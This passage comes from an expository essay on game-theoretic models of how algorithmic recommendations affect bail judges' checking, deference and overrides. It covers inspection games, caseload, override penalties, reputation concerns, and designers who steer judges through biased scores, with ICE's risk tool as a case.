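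Athey and colleagues find that an organization may do best with a less reliable AI when human effort falls sharply as the AI improves. If the human keeps the final say, the organization may even choose what they call an antagonistic AI, which is biased towards options the human dislikes, so that the human works to avoid having to use them. A company might accept that, but a court that did so would be deliberately giving judges bad advice about people's liberty, and some judges would follow it. The model also has an implication for how courts test tools before buying them. A new tool that beats the old one on past cases may still produce worse decisions, because the test leaves out the drop in the judge's effort.

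### An inspection game

So far the quality of the advice has been fixed. But if a firm knows that judges rarely check its advice, it has less reason to take care. Aghion and Tirole point out that such cases need another kind of model, in which both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct and more checking makes the agent behave better. The simplest such model is the inspection game.

This version is an illustration with invented numbers, in units unrelated to the bail losses of 1 and 3. The designer is a private supplier that also prepares the data for each case. It can be careful and match every criminal record to the right person, or be careless and save 3. The judge loses 2 by checking the output, but can then correct any careless errors in time. A judge who accepts the output unread loses 20 if the supplier was careless. A supplier caught being careless pays a fine of 10. Neither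 side sees the other's choice before making its own.

| | Judge checks | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier is careful | Supplier 0, judge −2 | Supplier 0, judge 0 |
| Supplier is careless | Supplier −7, judge −2 | Supplier 3, judge −20 |

No cell of this table is stable. If the judge always checks, the supplier is careful, so checking is wasted effort. But if the judge stops checking, the supplier turns careless, and checking becomes worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is mixed, with each side randomizing at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

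If the supplier is careless in a share *x* of cases, the judge loses an average of 20*x* by accepting without checking and 2 by checking, so the judge is indifferent when *x* is 10%. If the judge checks a share *y* of cases, the supplier saves 3 by being careless but loses an average of 10*y* in fines, so the supplier is indifferent when *y* is 30%. In equilibrium, the supplier is therefore careless in 10% of cases and the judge leaves 70% of those unchecked, so carelessness goes undetected in 7% of all cases.

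The judge's payoffs determine how often the supplier is careless, and the supplier's payoffs determine how often the judge checks. Halving the effort of checking, perhaps by putting the source records beside the score, therefore halves carelessness to 5%. The judge still checks 30% of cases, so undetected carelessness falls from 7% to 3.5%. Doubling the fine instead leaves carelessness at 10%. Half as much checking is then enough to keep the supplier indifferent, so the judge checks only 15% of cases and undetected carelessness rises from 7% to 8.5%.

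The judge is no worse off after the fine increases, because the expected loss stays at 2 per case. The part of that loss due to checking falls from 0.6 to 0.3, while the part due to undetected carelessness rises from 1.4 to 1.7. The defendants whose records the supplier mixed up bear more of the errors.

The result about fines comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis's *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), which models drivers who may speed and police who may patrol. In that model, higher fines reduce patrols but leave speeding unchanged. Tsebelis calls expecting otherwise the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", the mistake of treating a reactive opponent like the weather. The way to reduce violations is to change the monitor's payoffs. In the illustration, doubling the judge's loss from accepting careless output to 40 has the same effect on carelessness as halving the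 checking cost. Liability rules can raise that loss, and the economists Obidzinski and Oytana have modeled how such rules affect effort.

### Who moves first, and who can see what

As evidence, Tsebelis cites a 1978 review that could not confirm that harsher penalties deter crime. This is weak support, since noisy data would also leave a real effect unconfirmed. Tsebelis also held that his theoretical result survives when the two sides move in turn. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, reply that it fails when the policy-maker moves first. They add that even with simultaneous moves, the result requires discrete options and small changes in payoffs.

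The disagreement comes from Tsebelis's assumption that the police are free to cut back their patrols. If they patrolled more than the equilibrium amount, drivers would stop speeding, and the police would then want to patrol less. Suppose instead that a court adopts a rule requiring it to check a random 31% of outputs. Carelessness saves the supplier 3 but costs it 3.1 in expected fines, so the supplier is always careful. The court spends 0.62 per case, compared with a loss of 2 before. Higher fines now help too, because with a fine of 20 the court needs to check only 16% of outputs.

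Game theorists have studied this problem in arms control, where an inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows that if the inspector can commit to a random schedule, the other side obeys the law for as long as any inspections remain, even though the schedule is the same one the inspector would use without commitment.

The promise to check is hard to keep. After a year in which every check finds nothing, the next one looks like a waste of time, and for the judge in that hearing it is. Someone outside the courtroom has to enforce the rule, and a log can show them whether the checks took place.

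Reputation can partly replace a binding rule. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco argues that Tsebelis should have modeled a repeated game. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, studied a single long-term inspector facing a population of short-sighted potential offenders, and found that an inspector who looks ahead does as well as one who can commit. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, analyzed an ongoing relationship and found that inspections at regular, predictable intervals are enough to achieve the highest possible compliance. These results fit a court administration or a regulator better than a single judge, who sees only some of a supplier's work and may move to another court.

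Commitment also complicates the advice to change the monitor's payoffs. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, finds that when the inspector commits first, stronger incentives to enforce the law can lead to more violations. In the illustration, this could happen if the judge earned a bonus above about 47 for each careless output caught. The judge would then do better to announce a checking rate slightly below 30%, let the supplier be careless every time, and collect the bonuses. No court would pay that much, but a smaller reward for finding faults would also make it more attractive to let the supplier be careless.

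In another variation, the judge sees the supplier's quality before deciding whether to check. More realistically, the judge knows only the supplier's average record, say from a published audit. A supplier that moves first can then choose to be careless in just under 10% of cases. At that rate the judge has no reason to check, so all of the carelessness goes undetected. Publishing an accurate average therefore raises undetected carelessness from 7% to almost 10%. If the judge could instead recognize careless outputs at a glance, the judge would check exactly those and the supplier would produce none, but checking would then take almost no effort, contrary to the premise of this view.

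Finally, a judge can check more or less thoroughly. A glance at the name and date of birth takes seconds, while a call to another court may take an hour. Suppose the effort needed for each extra bit of thoroughness rises in proportion to how thorough the check already is, and that effort is scaled so that the supplier again starts out careless 10% of the time and the judge has a 30% chance of catching it. When the fine doubles, a 15% chance of being caught is enough to keep the supplier indifferent between care and carelessness. The last bit of thoroughness in this lighter check takes half as much effort, so only half as much carelessness is needed to justify it, and carelessness falls to 5%.

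The table gives undetected carelessness in each version.

| Version of the game | Starting point | Checking cost halved | Fine doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once, check or accept | 7% | 3.5% | 8.5% |
| Both choose at once, checks vary in thoroughness | 7% | 3.5% | 4.25% |
| Supplier moves first, judge knows its average record | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Court commits to random checks | 0% | 0%, at half the cost | 0%, with half the checks |

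Tsebelis's result about fines depends on details that nobody could determine from a statute's text, so it is a weak argument against fines in general. It does give good reason to doubt that fines alone will work where judges decide for themselves whether to check. Making checking easier helps in all four versions, by halving either the errors that get through or the effort needed to prevent them.

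### Caseload

The cost of checking depends on what else the judge could do with the time. If a crowded list doubles that cost from 2 to 4, the supplier is careless 20% of the time in the new equilibrium of the first version of the game. The judge still checks 30% of cases, because that rate depends only on the supplier's costs. Undetected carelessness therefore doubles to 14% of cases, but an inspector who tracked only how often the judge opened the file would not detect the increase.

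Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, start from the queue itself. Cases arrive at random, an AI drafts an answer to each, and a human team reviews the drafts. Errors that escape come back later as extra work. From a quick look, the reviewer can estimate the chance that a draft contains an error, and it is worth checking only when that chance exceeds

congestion cost ÷ (review skill × cost of an escaped error).

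The congestion cost is the harm an hour of review causes by delaying everyone waiting in the queue. Review skill measures how fast checking reduces the remaining risk. With a skill of 2 per hour, an hour's work catches about 86% of errors. Suppose an escaped error does 10 units of harm. On a quiet day with a congestion cost of 1 unit per hour, the reviewer checks every draft with more than a 5% chance of error. On a busy day with a congestion cost of 4, that threshold rises to 20%. The drafts still checked on the busy day also get less time. For example, a draft with a 40% chance of error gets about an hour on the quiet day and 21 minutes on the busy one.

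Difficult cases also make the queue worse by themselves. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's calculations, cases arrive at the same rate but more of the drafts are risky. The extra review and rework make the team's time so much scarcer that the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers therefore let more doubtful drafts through just as doubtful drafts become more common. After a weekend of mass arrests, a bail court could have many defendants and unusual files at the same time.

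Bartolucci and Vivo show that software may not free time for careful checking. In their example, a case takes an hour by hand or half an hour to review with AI help, but 15% of the AI-assisted cases return and need more than two hours' extra work. The average time per case falls to 0.85 hours. Average waiting times still get longer, unless the team would have been busy more than about 76% of the time under the old system, because a few very long cases delay everyone behind them. In a court, the returning cases would be appeals and repeat bail hearings. Many wrongful detentions never return in that form, which shortens the queue but leaves those errors unreviewed.

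The algorithm's error rate matters as well, though less than one might expect. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks a draft for a single important error. If there is one, finding it takes five minutes on average and repairing it takes ten. If it escapes, it costs 600 minutes later. Checking pays only when the chance of an error is above

5 ÷ (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85%.

Above that rate, a worker with correct beliefs keeps checking until the chance that an undetected error remains has fallen to 0.85%. A tool that errs in 10% of cases gets about 12 minutes of checking, and one that errs in 2% gets about four, but in both cases 0.85% of the drafts go out with an error. The better tool saves time without making the final work more accurate. Accuracy starts to improve only when the tool is so good that nobody checks it. The share of drafts with errors stays exactly constant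 only under certain assumptions about how detection works, and Lijo finds that it drifts somewhat under others. Faster checking, by contrast, improves accuracy immediately. If finding an error took half as long, half as many drafts would go out with one.

These figures assume that the worker knows the tool's error rate. Suppose the tool errs in 10% of cases but the worker believes it errs in 1%. The worker then checks each case for less than a minute and misses errors in about 8.5% of cases. This appears to save roughly 12 minutes per case, but it is a net loss of 33.5 minutes after counting the time later lost to errors. Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs against company filings. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when told the correct rate, and it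 passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. Its checking was all or nothing, whereas the model predicts a gradual change, and one AI reviewer is weak evidence about judges.

Showing that it is safe to stop checking also takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, someone has to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. A bail court could do this for mismatched records, but not for mistaken predictions about people it detains, because it can't observe what they would have done if released.

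The threshold depends most of all on who loses the 600 minutes. If the worker bears only a tenth of that loss, the figure in the formula drops to 60 and the threshold rises to 10%, so a tool that is wrong in one case out of ten would get no checking at all. A judge is in this position whenever the harm from an error falls mainly on someone else and nobody can trace the error back to the judge. This is much more true of wrongful detentions than of wrongful releases, so a judge who decides how much to check based on personal consequences will examine release recommendations closely and approve detention recommendations without checking.

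## Third view: a recommendation changes what the judge stands to lose

A judge can assess a case correctly and still follow a bad recommendation. Suppose the judge in the bail hearing has read the file, listened to the brother and correctly put the risk of misconduct at 20%. That is below the release threshold of 25%, so the judge should override the recommendation to detain. But if the defendant is released and absconds, the newspapers can blame the judge for ignoring a warning. Detention carries no such risk, so the judge has a personal reason to detain the defendant despite knowing that release is the right decision.

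### Two sets of losses

McLaughlin and Spiess built their model to study this problem. The players and the order of play are as before, but the losses are different. The designer bears only the loss to society, while the judge also bears an override penalty if a decision against the recommendation turns out to be wrong. This penalty is Δ_II for a failed release after a "detain" recommendation and Δ_I for a wrongful detention after a "release" recommendation.

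| Recommendation | Decision | Society's loss, harmless defendant | Society's loss, misconduct | Judge's loss, harmless defendant | Judge's loss, misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain | Detain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Detain | Release | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 + Δ_II |
| Release | Detain | 1 | 0 | 1 + Δ_I | 0 |
| Release | Release | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The judge now has two release thresholds, one for each recommendation:

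- after "detain", *c_I* / (*c_I* + *c_II* + Δ_II)
- after "release", (*c_I* + Δ_I) / (*c_I* + *c_II* + Δ_I)

Let Δ_II be 4 and Δ_I be 0. After a recommendation to detain, the threshold falls from 25% to 1/8, or 12.5%. For the defendant with a 20% risk, the judge's expected loss is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 from release and 0.8 from detention, so the judge detains. Society's expected loss is 0.8 from detention and would have been 0.6 from release. Any penalty above 1 would have led to the same decision. The judge never incurs the penalty because there was no override, so a search for judges punished for overriding would find none in this court.

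In the running example of 1,000 defendants, the judge now detains everyone the algorithm recommends detaining, whether or not a relative comes to court. The total loss rises from 376 to 400, the same loss that a judge with no private information could achieve.

With a weaker algorithm, the penalty can make the advice do net harm. Suppose the algorithm wrongly recommends detention for 240 of the 800 harmless defendants instead of 160. A judge who knows only whether a relative has come has a loss of 440. Adding the weaker recommendation reduces this to 408 if there is no penalty, but raises it to 480 if the penalty is 4. The argument that more information cannot hurt depends on the judge being able to ignore it, which this judge can't do. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings every rule for giving recommendations is worse than giving none. Their example combines very high penalties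 with a judge whose own information is much better than the algorithm's.

A penalty can also improve decisions if the judge's own aims are wrong. A judge who considers the two errors equally bad would release at any risk up to 50%. A penalty of 2 lowers that judge's threshold after "detain" to 1/(1 + 1 + 2), which is the 25% that society wants. After "release", the threshold stays at 50%, so the judge is still too lenient.

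### Blame and loss aversion

McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons to expect a penalty, one of which is institutional. A doctor accused of malpractice has to show that the treatment followed accepted practice, and a hiring manager can more easily defend a bad hire whom the software rated highly. People who review a judge's written opinion may know how the case turned out, which the judge did not, and may think less of the reasoning because of it. Only failed releases come to light and draw this kind of blame, so Δ_II is probably large and Δ_I close to zero.

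The other reason is psychological and applies even if no one else sees the decision. Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, measured from some reference point. Here that point is the result the judge would have had by following the recommendation. After a recommendation to detain, a release that goes well is a gain of 1, since it avoids a wrongful detention, and one that goes badly is a loss of 3. If losses weigh 2⅓ times as much as gains, the bad release feels like a loss of 7, the same as if a penalty of 4 were added. In general, a judge who multiplies losses by λ acts as if Δ_I were (λ − 1)*c_I* and Δ_II were (λ − 1)*c_II*.

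The two explanations predict different behavior. With the same λ of 2⅓, Δ_I is 4/3, and the threshold after "release" rises from 25% to about 44%. A loss-averse judge therefore follows both recommendations too often, whereas a judge who fears bad press mainly follows "detain" too often.

Evidence from elections favors blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Loss aversion should not vary with the electoral calendar. Rates of pretrial misconduct changed little, so the extra caution seems to have bought little safety. (Elections may change other things about a judge's work too, and Albright uses bail decisions in Kentucky to separate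 the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it.)

Experiments on medical liability suggest that the blame is real. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes research with more than 1,300 participants, who held radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. In a later experiment covered by Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a scan that AI had flagged as abnormal. Visible care reduced the blame, as 75% of mock jurors found fault with a radiologist who had looked at the scan once after the flag, and 53% with one who had looked twice. A missed bleed after an AI warning resembles a failed release after a "detain" recommendation, but these participants were judging doctors in invented cases, and voters or appeal courts may treat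 judges differently.

Paperwork that every override requires is another kind of cost, since the judge bears it even when the override turns out well.

### Recommending detention less often

In the two-signal example, with *H* for the judge's evidence and *M* for the algorithm's, a recommendation that split *M* at 1/2 gave an expected loss of 0.1875, and the judge overrode "detain" for defendants with *H* up to 0.125. A penalty of 4 halves that limit to 0.0625 and raises the loss to 0.1953. If the penalty is so high that the judge never overrides "detain", the loss is 0.2188. With no advice, the judge's loss is 0.375, so in this example even an extreme penalty removes only a sixth of the algorithm's benefit.

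A designer who expects this reaction can do better by changing the cut-off. When the judge never overrides "detain", *H* does not affect what happens to those defendants. The designer should therefore recommend detention for fewer defendants, so that the judge decides more cases using both kinds of evidence. The best cut-off moves from 1/2 to 4/7, and the algorithm recommends detention in 43% of cases instead of 50%. Because "release" now covers some riskier defendants, the judge follows that recommendation only when *H* is at most 0.571, instead of 0.625. The loss falls from 0.2188 to 0.2143.

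McLaughlin and Spiess prove more generally that the designer should give a recommendation less often if the judge faces a greater penalty for overriding it. The proof covers only small penalties and needs the independence assumption described under the first view. The benefit may also be slight. In the extreme case just described, the new cut-off recovers a seventh of the damage. With a penalty of 4, the best cut-off leads to a detention recommendation in 48% of cases and reduces the loss only from 0.1953 to 0.1950. A court would gain far more by removing the penalty than by adjusting the cut-off to account for it.

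### Withholding the recommendation

The designer can also let the algorithm give no recommendation in uncertain cases. If the judge faces no penalty for a failed release when there was no recommendation, the judge is free to use private information about the defendants for whom the algorithm's predictions are least certain. The table shows the expected loss in the two-signal example, with the best cut-offs in each case.

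| What the algorithm can recommend | No penalty | Judge never overrides "detain" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| "Release" or "detain" | 0.1875 | 0.2143 |
| "Release", "detain" or no recommendation | 0.125 | 0.1364 |

In the bottom right cell, the algorithm recommends detention for 27% of defendants and makes no recommendation for 36%. The third option reduces the loss by 0.0625 without a penalty and by 0.0779 with one. Most of the gain therefore comes from having three messages instead of two, which gives the judge more information about *M*. The rest comes from exposing fewer decisions to the penalty.

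Withholding the algorithm's output is harder to justify when the judge would otherwise see the full score, because it then only removes information, but McLaughlin and Spiess show that it can still help. In their second example, both errors carry a loss of 1 and the probability of misconduct is the average of *H* and *M*, so the judge should release defendants whose probability of misconduct is at most 50%. The algorithm's score, based on *M* alone, runs from 25% to 75%, and the judge treats any score above 50% as a recommendation to detain. With a penalty of 2, the judge never releases anyone with such a score.

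When the judge sees every score, the expected loss is 0.333 without the penalty and 0.354 with it. When the judge sees no scores, the loss is 0.375. If the algorithm withholds only the scores between about 40% and 60%, the best band centered on 50%, the loss with the penalty is 0.340. Withholding these scores therefore removes about two thirds of the loss that the penalty adds.

Hiding scores also deprives the judge of information. The algorithm now gives no score for 41% of defendants, and the judge treats a defendant with a hidden score of 41% exactly like one with a hidden score of 59% if *H* is the same. For defendants with scores just below 50%, there was no penalty to avoid, so hiding the score only leaves the judge knowing less. If judges faced no penalty, hiding scores would make decisions slightly worse, with a loss of 0.336 instead of 0.333. A court should therefore have evidence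 that its judges fear overriding the algorithm before it hides scores from them.

A missing score must also not act as a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the judge treats a missing score as the average of the scores withheld, so this average has to lie at the judge's threshold. In the running example, where the threshold is 25%, judges would learn to read a missing score as a warning if the tool withheld every score between 20% and 60%. And if a reporter or an appeal court can later find the withheld score in a log, the judge faces the penalty again.

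Under the first view, the judge should see the score as well as the recommendation. In this model, a judge who has the score learns nothing more from the word "detain", which can only add a penalty. Removing the word is a better remedy than hiding the score because the judge keeps the information, although a high score may still act as a recommendation on its own.

### Judges who want to look able

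Concern for reputation can also push judges the other way. Levy (2005), in *Careerist judges and the appeals process*, models a judge who wants a reputation for ability, perhaps to win promotion. Earlier decisions, which do not bind the judge, point to the correct ruling with probability *q*. The judge's own reading of the case is correct with probability *t*, which can be anything from 50% to 100%. Only the judge knows *t*. After the ruling, the losing side decides whether to appeal, and the appeal court always rules correctly. An evaluator then assesses the judge's ability.

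If appeals were impossible, a judge who cared only about being right would contradict precedent only when *t* was above *q*. Few judges should therefore contradict precedent that is 90% reliable. But contradicting strong precedent makes sense only for a judge who reads the law reliably, so doing it is a sign of ability, and less able judges want to give the same sign. In Levy's equilibrium, every judge with *t* above 62.5% contradicts precedent whenever their own reading differs from it, however strong the precedent is. The model spreads ability evenly between 50% and 100%, so this is at least three quarters of all judges. For example, if a judge with *t* = 70% disagrees with precedent that is 90% reliable, the precedent is still right with a probability of 79% by Bayes' rule, but the judge rules against it.

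Fear of an appeal discourages the weakest judges from contradicting precedent. Losing parties appeal more often when a judge has contradicted it, and a reversal damages the judge's reputation. Levy finds that two apparent remedies make bluffing more common. If the evaluators are senior judges who can always work out the right answer, following precedent no longer protects weak judges from exposure, so they contradict it more often. If the appeal court sometimes reverses correct rulings to protect precedent, a reversal no longer proves a mistake and does less harm to a judge's reputation. The override penalty, which causes too much deference in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, limits bluffing in Levy's.

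*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) replaces precedent with an algorithm. Skilled workers predict better than the algorithm and unskilled workers predict worse, and the manager sees the algorithm's output, the worker's forecast and the outcome. Forecasts would be most accurate if unskilled workers always followed the algorithm, but this cannot be an equilibrium, because an override would then prove skill and every worker would override. In one numerical case, the algorithm is right 60% of the time, skilled workers 62% and unskilled workers 55%. Unskilled workers who disagree with the algorithm follow it only about 1.5% of the time. Average accuracy would be 61% if workers used the algorithm ideally, but it is 58.5% in equilibrium, which is worse than the algorithm alone.

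Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This is consistent with judges overriding to protect their reputations, but it isn't proof, because honest mistakes would produce the same figure.

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) isolates the motive in an experiment outside court. Almog hired 450 online workers to categorize images with AI recommendations, and an evaluator's opinion influenced who would get better-paid work later. When the evaluator could see only accuracy, workers changed their answer to match the AI in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often they did this, the rate fell to 26.2%, and accuracy dropped from 79.1% to 76.4%. The workers knew that the evaluator had been told to consider only expected accuracy. Telling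 them that the evaluator had been assured of their good track record did not help.

Their fear was reasonable. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another. The workers lowered a colleague's rating slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer, even though their pay depended only on picking accurate partners.

### Deference or defiance

A small extension of the bail example shows when each effect wins. Suppose a judge who releases against a "detain" recommendation suffers the penalty Δ_II if the release fails, but gains *g* in reputation if it succeeds. The threshold after "detain" becomes

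(1 + *g*) / (4 + Δ_II + *g*).

It equals the correct 25% when Δ_II is three times *g*, the same ratio as between the harms of the two errors. With a penalty of 4, a gain of 4/3 cancels the distortion. With a smaller gain the judge defers too much, and with a larger one the judge overrides too much. In Levy's and Weitzner's models, the gain shrinks as more weak judges override.

Both numbers depend on what observers can see. Voters who hear about a single failed release know that the judge ignored a warning, but they never hear about the successful overrides, so Δ_II is large and *g* is small. The evaluators in Almog's experiment saw overall accuracy and how often each worker switched to the AI's answer. They could not identify individual errors made against its advice, so workers had less to fear from any one override. A chief judge who reads annual agreement rates has similar information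 and may encourage needless overrides, while a reporter following one case encourages deference.

Overriding can be a deliberate signal of ability only if judges know how able they are. Weitzner notes that in most models of this type, experts do not know their own ability. A new judge who doesn't know whether to trust their own reading of defendants has less reason to bluff by overriding the algorithm, and if the algorithm has a good reputation, agreeing with it is the safer way to look competent.

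Weitzner suggests showing the algorithm's output only to the worker, so that nobody else can compare it with the worker's decision. This would also remove the override penalty that comes from public blame, but not the one that comes from loss aversion. However, developers will want to see the output, and in court the defendant has a strong claim to see it, so secrecy is a poor general solution.

The models of reputation also assume that somebody can find out whether the judge or the algorithm was right. At a bail hearing, that is possible only if the defendant is released. A judge who wants to appear independent can therefore override "release" recommendations and detain, with no risk of being proved wrong. Observers who understood this would give the judge no credit for overriding, but voters might. If they do, a judge who fears blame will follow the algorithm and a judge who wants to look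 independent will override it, and both will detain too many people.

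## Fourth view: the adviser may want a different decision

McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the designer wants what is best for society. A real designer may want more or less detention than the judge does. The judge then has to treat the recommendation like advice from a salesman, who may know the product well but also wants to sell it.

### Where the disagreement comes from

A vendor that could lose its contract after a released defendant commits a serious crime has a reason to set a low cut-off, while a court administration with a full jail has a reason to set a high one. A ministry may find software a convenient way to carry out its detention policy.

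This last case is well documented in US immigration detention. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software called the Risk Classification Assessment to advise its officers on whom to detain. According to The Intercept (2020), the tool originally had four possible outputs: detention without bond, detention with the possibility of bond, release, and referral to a supervisor. In June 2017, ICE removed "release". ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* quotes an agency spokesman confirming the change, which followed an executive order calling for an end to "catch and release". Officers still made the final decision. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) reports that ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by two thirds, and that the tool began recommending detention in more than nine out of ten cases. This change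 was not due to a sudden rise in the risk posed by the people ICE arrested.

Disagreement can also arise without anyone intending it. The *Online Appendix to Algorithmic Social Engineering*, by Bo Cowgill and Megan Stevenson, points out that nobody has reliable data on actual crime, so developers predict arrests or convictions, even if the judge using the tool cares about crime itself. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, the tool overstates that group's risk of offending.

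The human decision-maker can also have worse aims than the designer. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, give the example of a loan manager who favors applicants of his own race, while the algorithm serves the lender's interest in being repaid.

### Steering a judge who does not notice

Xu and Dean ask how far a designer can move the final decision through recommendations alone. They call any human decision-maker a judge, and they assume that the algorithm has every relevant fact the judge has.

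A designer can correct for someone who misreads scores in a fixed, known way. Suppose a loan manager underrates high probabilities, in effect taking the square root of the odds. An applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, or odds of 4 to 1. If the tool reports 80%, the manager acts as if the odds were 2 to 1, or 67%. A designer who knows this can have the tool report 94%, or odds of 16 to 1. The manager again takes the square root and arrives at 4 to 1, the correct 80%. Although the report is false, the manager makes the same decision as someone who read the true score accurately.

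The same method works on bias, but the results are more troubling. Suppose a bail judge is more lenient towards women, and a man and a woman both deserve a decision of 0.4 on a scale where higher is more favorable. In Xu and Dean's example, the tool has to report 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man. A defense lawyer who found out would object strongly that two defendants with the same estimate had received such different scores because of their sex.

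Steering fails when the decision the designer wants lies outside the range the judge will consider. For example, no score will persuade a judge who never releases murder defendants to release one. Within that range, the designer only needs to know how the judge responds, which can be learned from ordinary records. In Xu and Dean's main example, the records are sufficient if the cases vary and include two in which the judge sees the same facts but different scores. The designer can collect these data while the tool gives completely honest scores. A documentation rule might, for good reasons, require a log of each judge's decisions, but that log would also give a designer the data needed to steer each judge separately.

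ICE's change to its software was a cruder version of this, and officers did little to resist it. Hausman compared decisions just before and after the change and found that the share of people released fell by about half, from around 10% to around 5%. Once the tool recommended detention for nearly everyone, its recommendation carried much less information. An officer who reasoned like the judge in the bail example would have overridden it far more often, but officers overrode it only slightly more often than before.

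The ICE officers may have been following the recommendation without believing it. They answer to supervisors, who became more likely after the change to overrule an officer who ordered a release. That resembles an override penalty more than misleading the officers. Hausman also cannot separate the effect of removing "release" from that of changes to the flight-risk scores. The finding shows that a policy can change decisions through software, but it is weaker evidence that this would happen with bail judges, who are more independent than ICE officers.

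Cowgill and Stevenson (2020), in *Algorithmic Social Engineering*, doubt that a developer can steer judges by bending predictions to express a policy. Doing so makes the predictions less informative and gives a judge who disagrees with the policy reason to ignore them. In the appendix, they add that judges need no statistical skill to detect such an attempt, because advocates of a new algorithm often say publicly what they want it to achieve. They accept that steering could work on judges who are unaware of it. They recommend keeping predictions separate from preferences by making the tool's risk estimates as accurate as possible and debating the threshold openly.

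### What happens when the judge notices

Xu and Dean next let the two sides take turns. Suppose the judge is more lenient than the designer would like and wants to treat every defendant as if the odds of returning to court were twice what they are. The judge would then treat a defendant with a 50% chance of returning as if the chance were two-thirds.

1. The tool honestly reports 50%. The judge doubles the odds and treats the defendant like someone with a 67% chance.
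2. The designer sees this and has the tool report 33%. The judge doubles the odds and ends up at 50%, as the designer wants.
3. The judge realizes what has happened, works back from 33% to the true 50%, and treats the defendant like someone with a 67% chance again. In effect, the judge now multiplies the reported odds by four.
4. The designer has the tool report 20%, and the judge is back at 50%.

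The two sides never stop adjusting. By the designer's tenth adjustment, the tool divides the true odds by 1,024. Rounded to whole percentages, the score would be 0% for this defendant and 1% for a defendant with a 90% chance of returning. Neither side has gained a lasting advantage, and the score has lost almost all its meaning.

Both players in this story look only one step ahead. If they could foresee where this would lead, they would look for a way of communicating that neither had a reason to abandon.

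### Cheap talk

Economists call messages cheap talk when they cost nothing to send, nobody can verify them and they do not bind the sender. The standard model is Crawford and Sobel (1982), *Strategic Information Transmission*, and Xu and Dean adapt it to algorithms. Its main result is that a sender whose aims differ from the receiver's can credibly report only which of several intervals the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori found an error in the proof nearly forty years later, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in a corrigendum to the paper, also repaired it, and the theorem stands.)

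A simple numerical example shows why. Suppose a judge is releasing a defendant and has to choose a level of supervision from 0 (no conditions) to 1 (constant monitoring). The level that suits the facts of the case, ω (omega), is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The judge wants to order exactly ω. The tool's designer also rents out ankle monitors and wants ω + 0.05. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the level the judge orders and the level that side wants. The judge doesn't know ω, but the tool has access to it.

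The judge cannot rely on exact reports here. If the judge believed them, the designer would have the tool report 0.45 whenever the truth was 0.40, and the judge would learn to subtract 0.05, which would start the spiral again. Intervals work because they make small exaggerations impossible. Suppose the tool can report only "low", "medium" or "high", with cut points at 0.133 and 0.467, and the judge orders the midpoint of the reported interval: 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. For a case at 0.40, the designer would like 0.45. Reporting "medium" gives 0.3, which is 0.15 too low, but reporting "high" gives 0.733, which is 0.283 too high. The designer therefore does best by having the tool report "medium", which is the true interval.

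The cut points are the cases where the designer is indifferent between two adjacent messages. At 0.133 the designer wants 0.183, which is halfway between 0.067 and 0.3. At 0.467 the designer wants 0.517, halfway between 0.3 and 0.733. With a disagreement of *b*, each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. With *b* = 0.05, the lengths are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, which add up to 1. A fourth interval won't fit, because even if the first had zero length, the others would need 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. The longest interval is always at the top, so the designer's wish to exaggerate makes "high" the vaguest message.

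The judge's expected loss is 0.0159, compared with 0.0833 for a judge without advice who always orders 0.5. So three vague words from a biased source remove about four fifths of the loss. The table gives the best outcome the two sides can reach at other levels of disagreement. Its last column covers a remedy discussed later, in which somebody verifies that the tool reports ω exactly.

| Disagreement *b* | Most messages possible | Judge's loss | Designer's loss | Designer's loss if the tool must report the truth |
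|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0408 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.1008 | 0.0400 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.1458 | 0.0625 |

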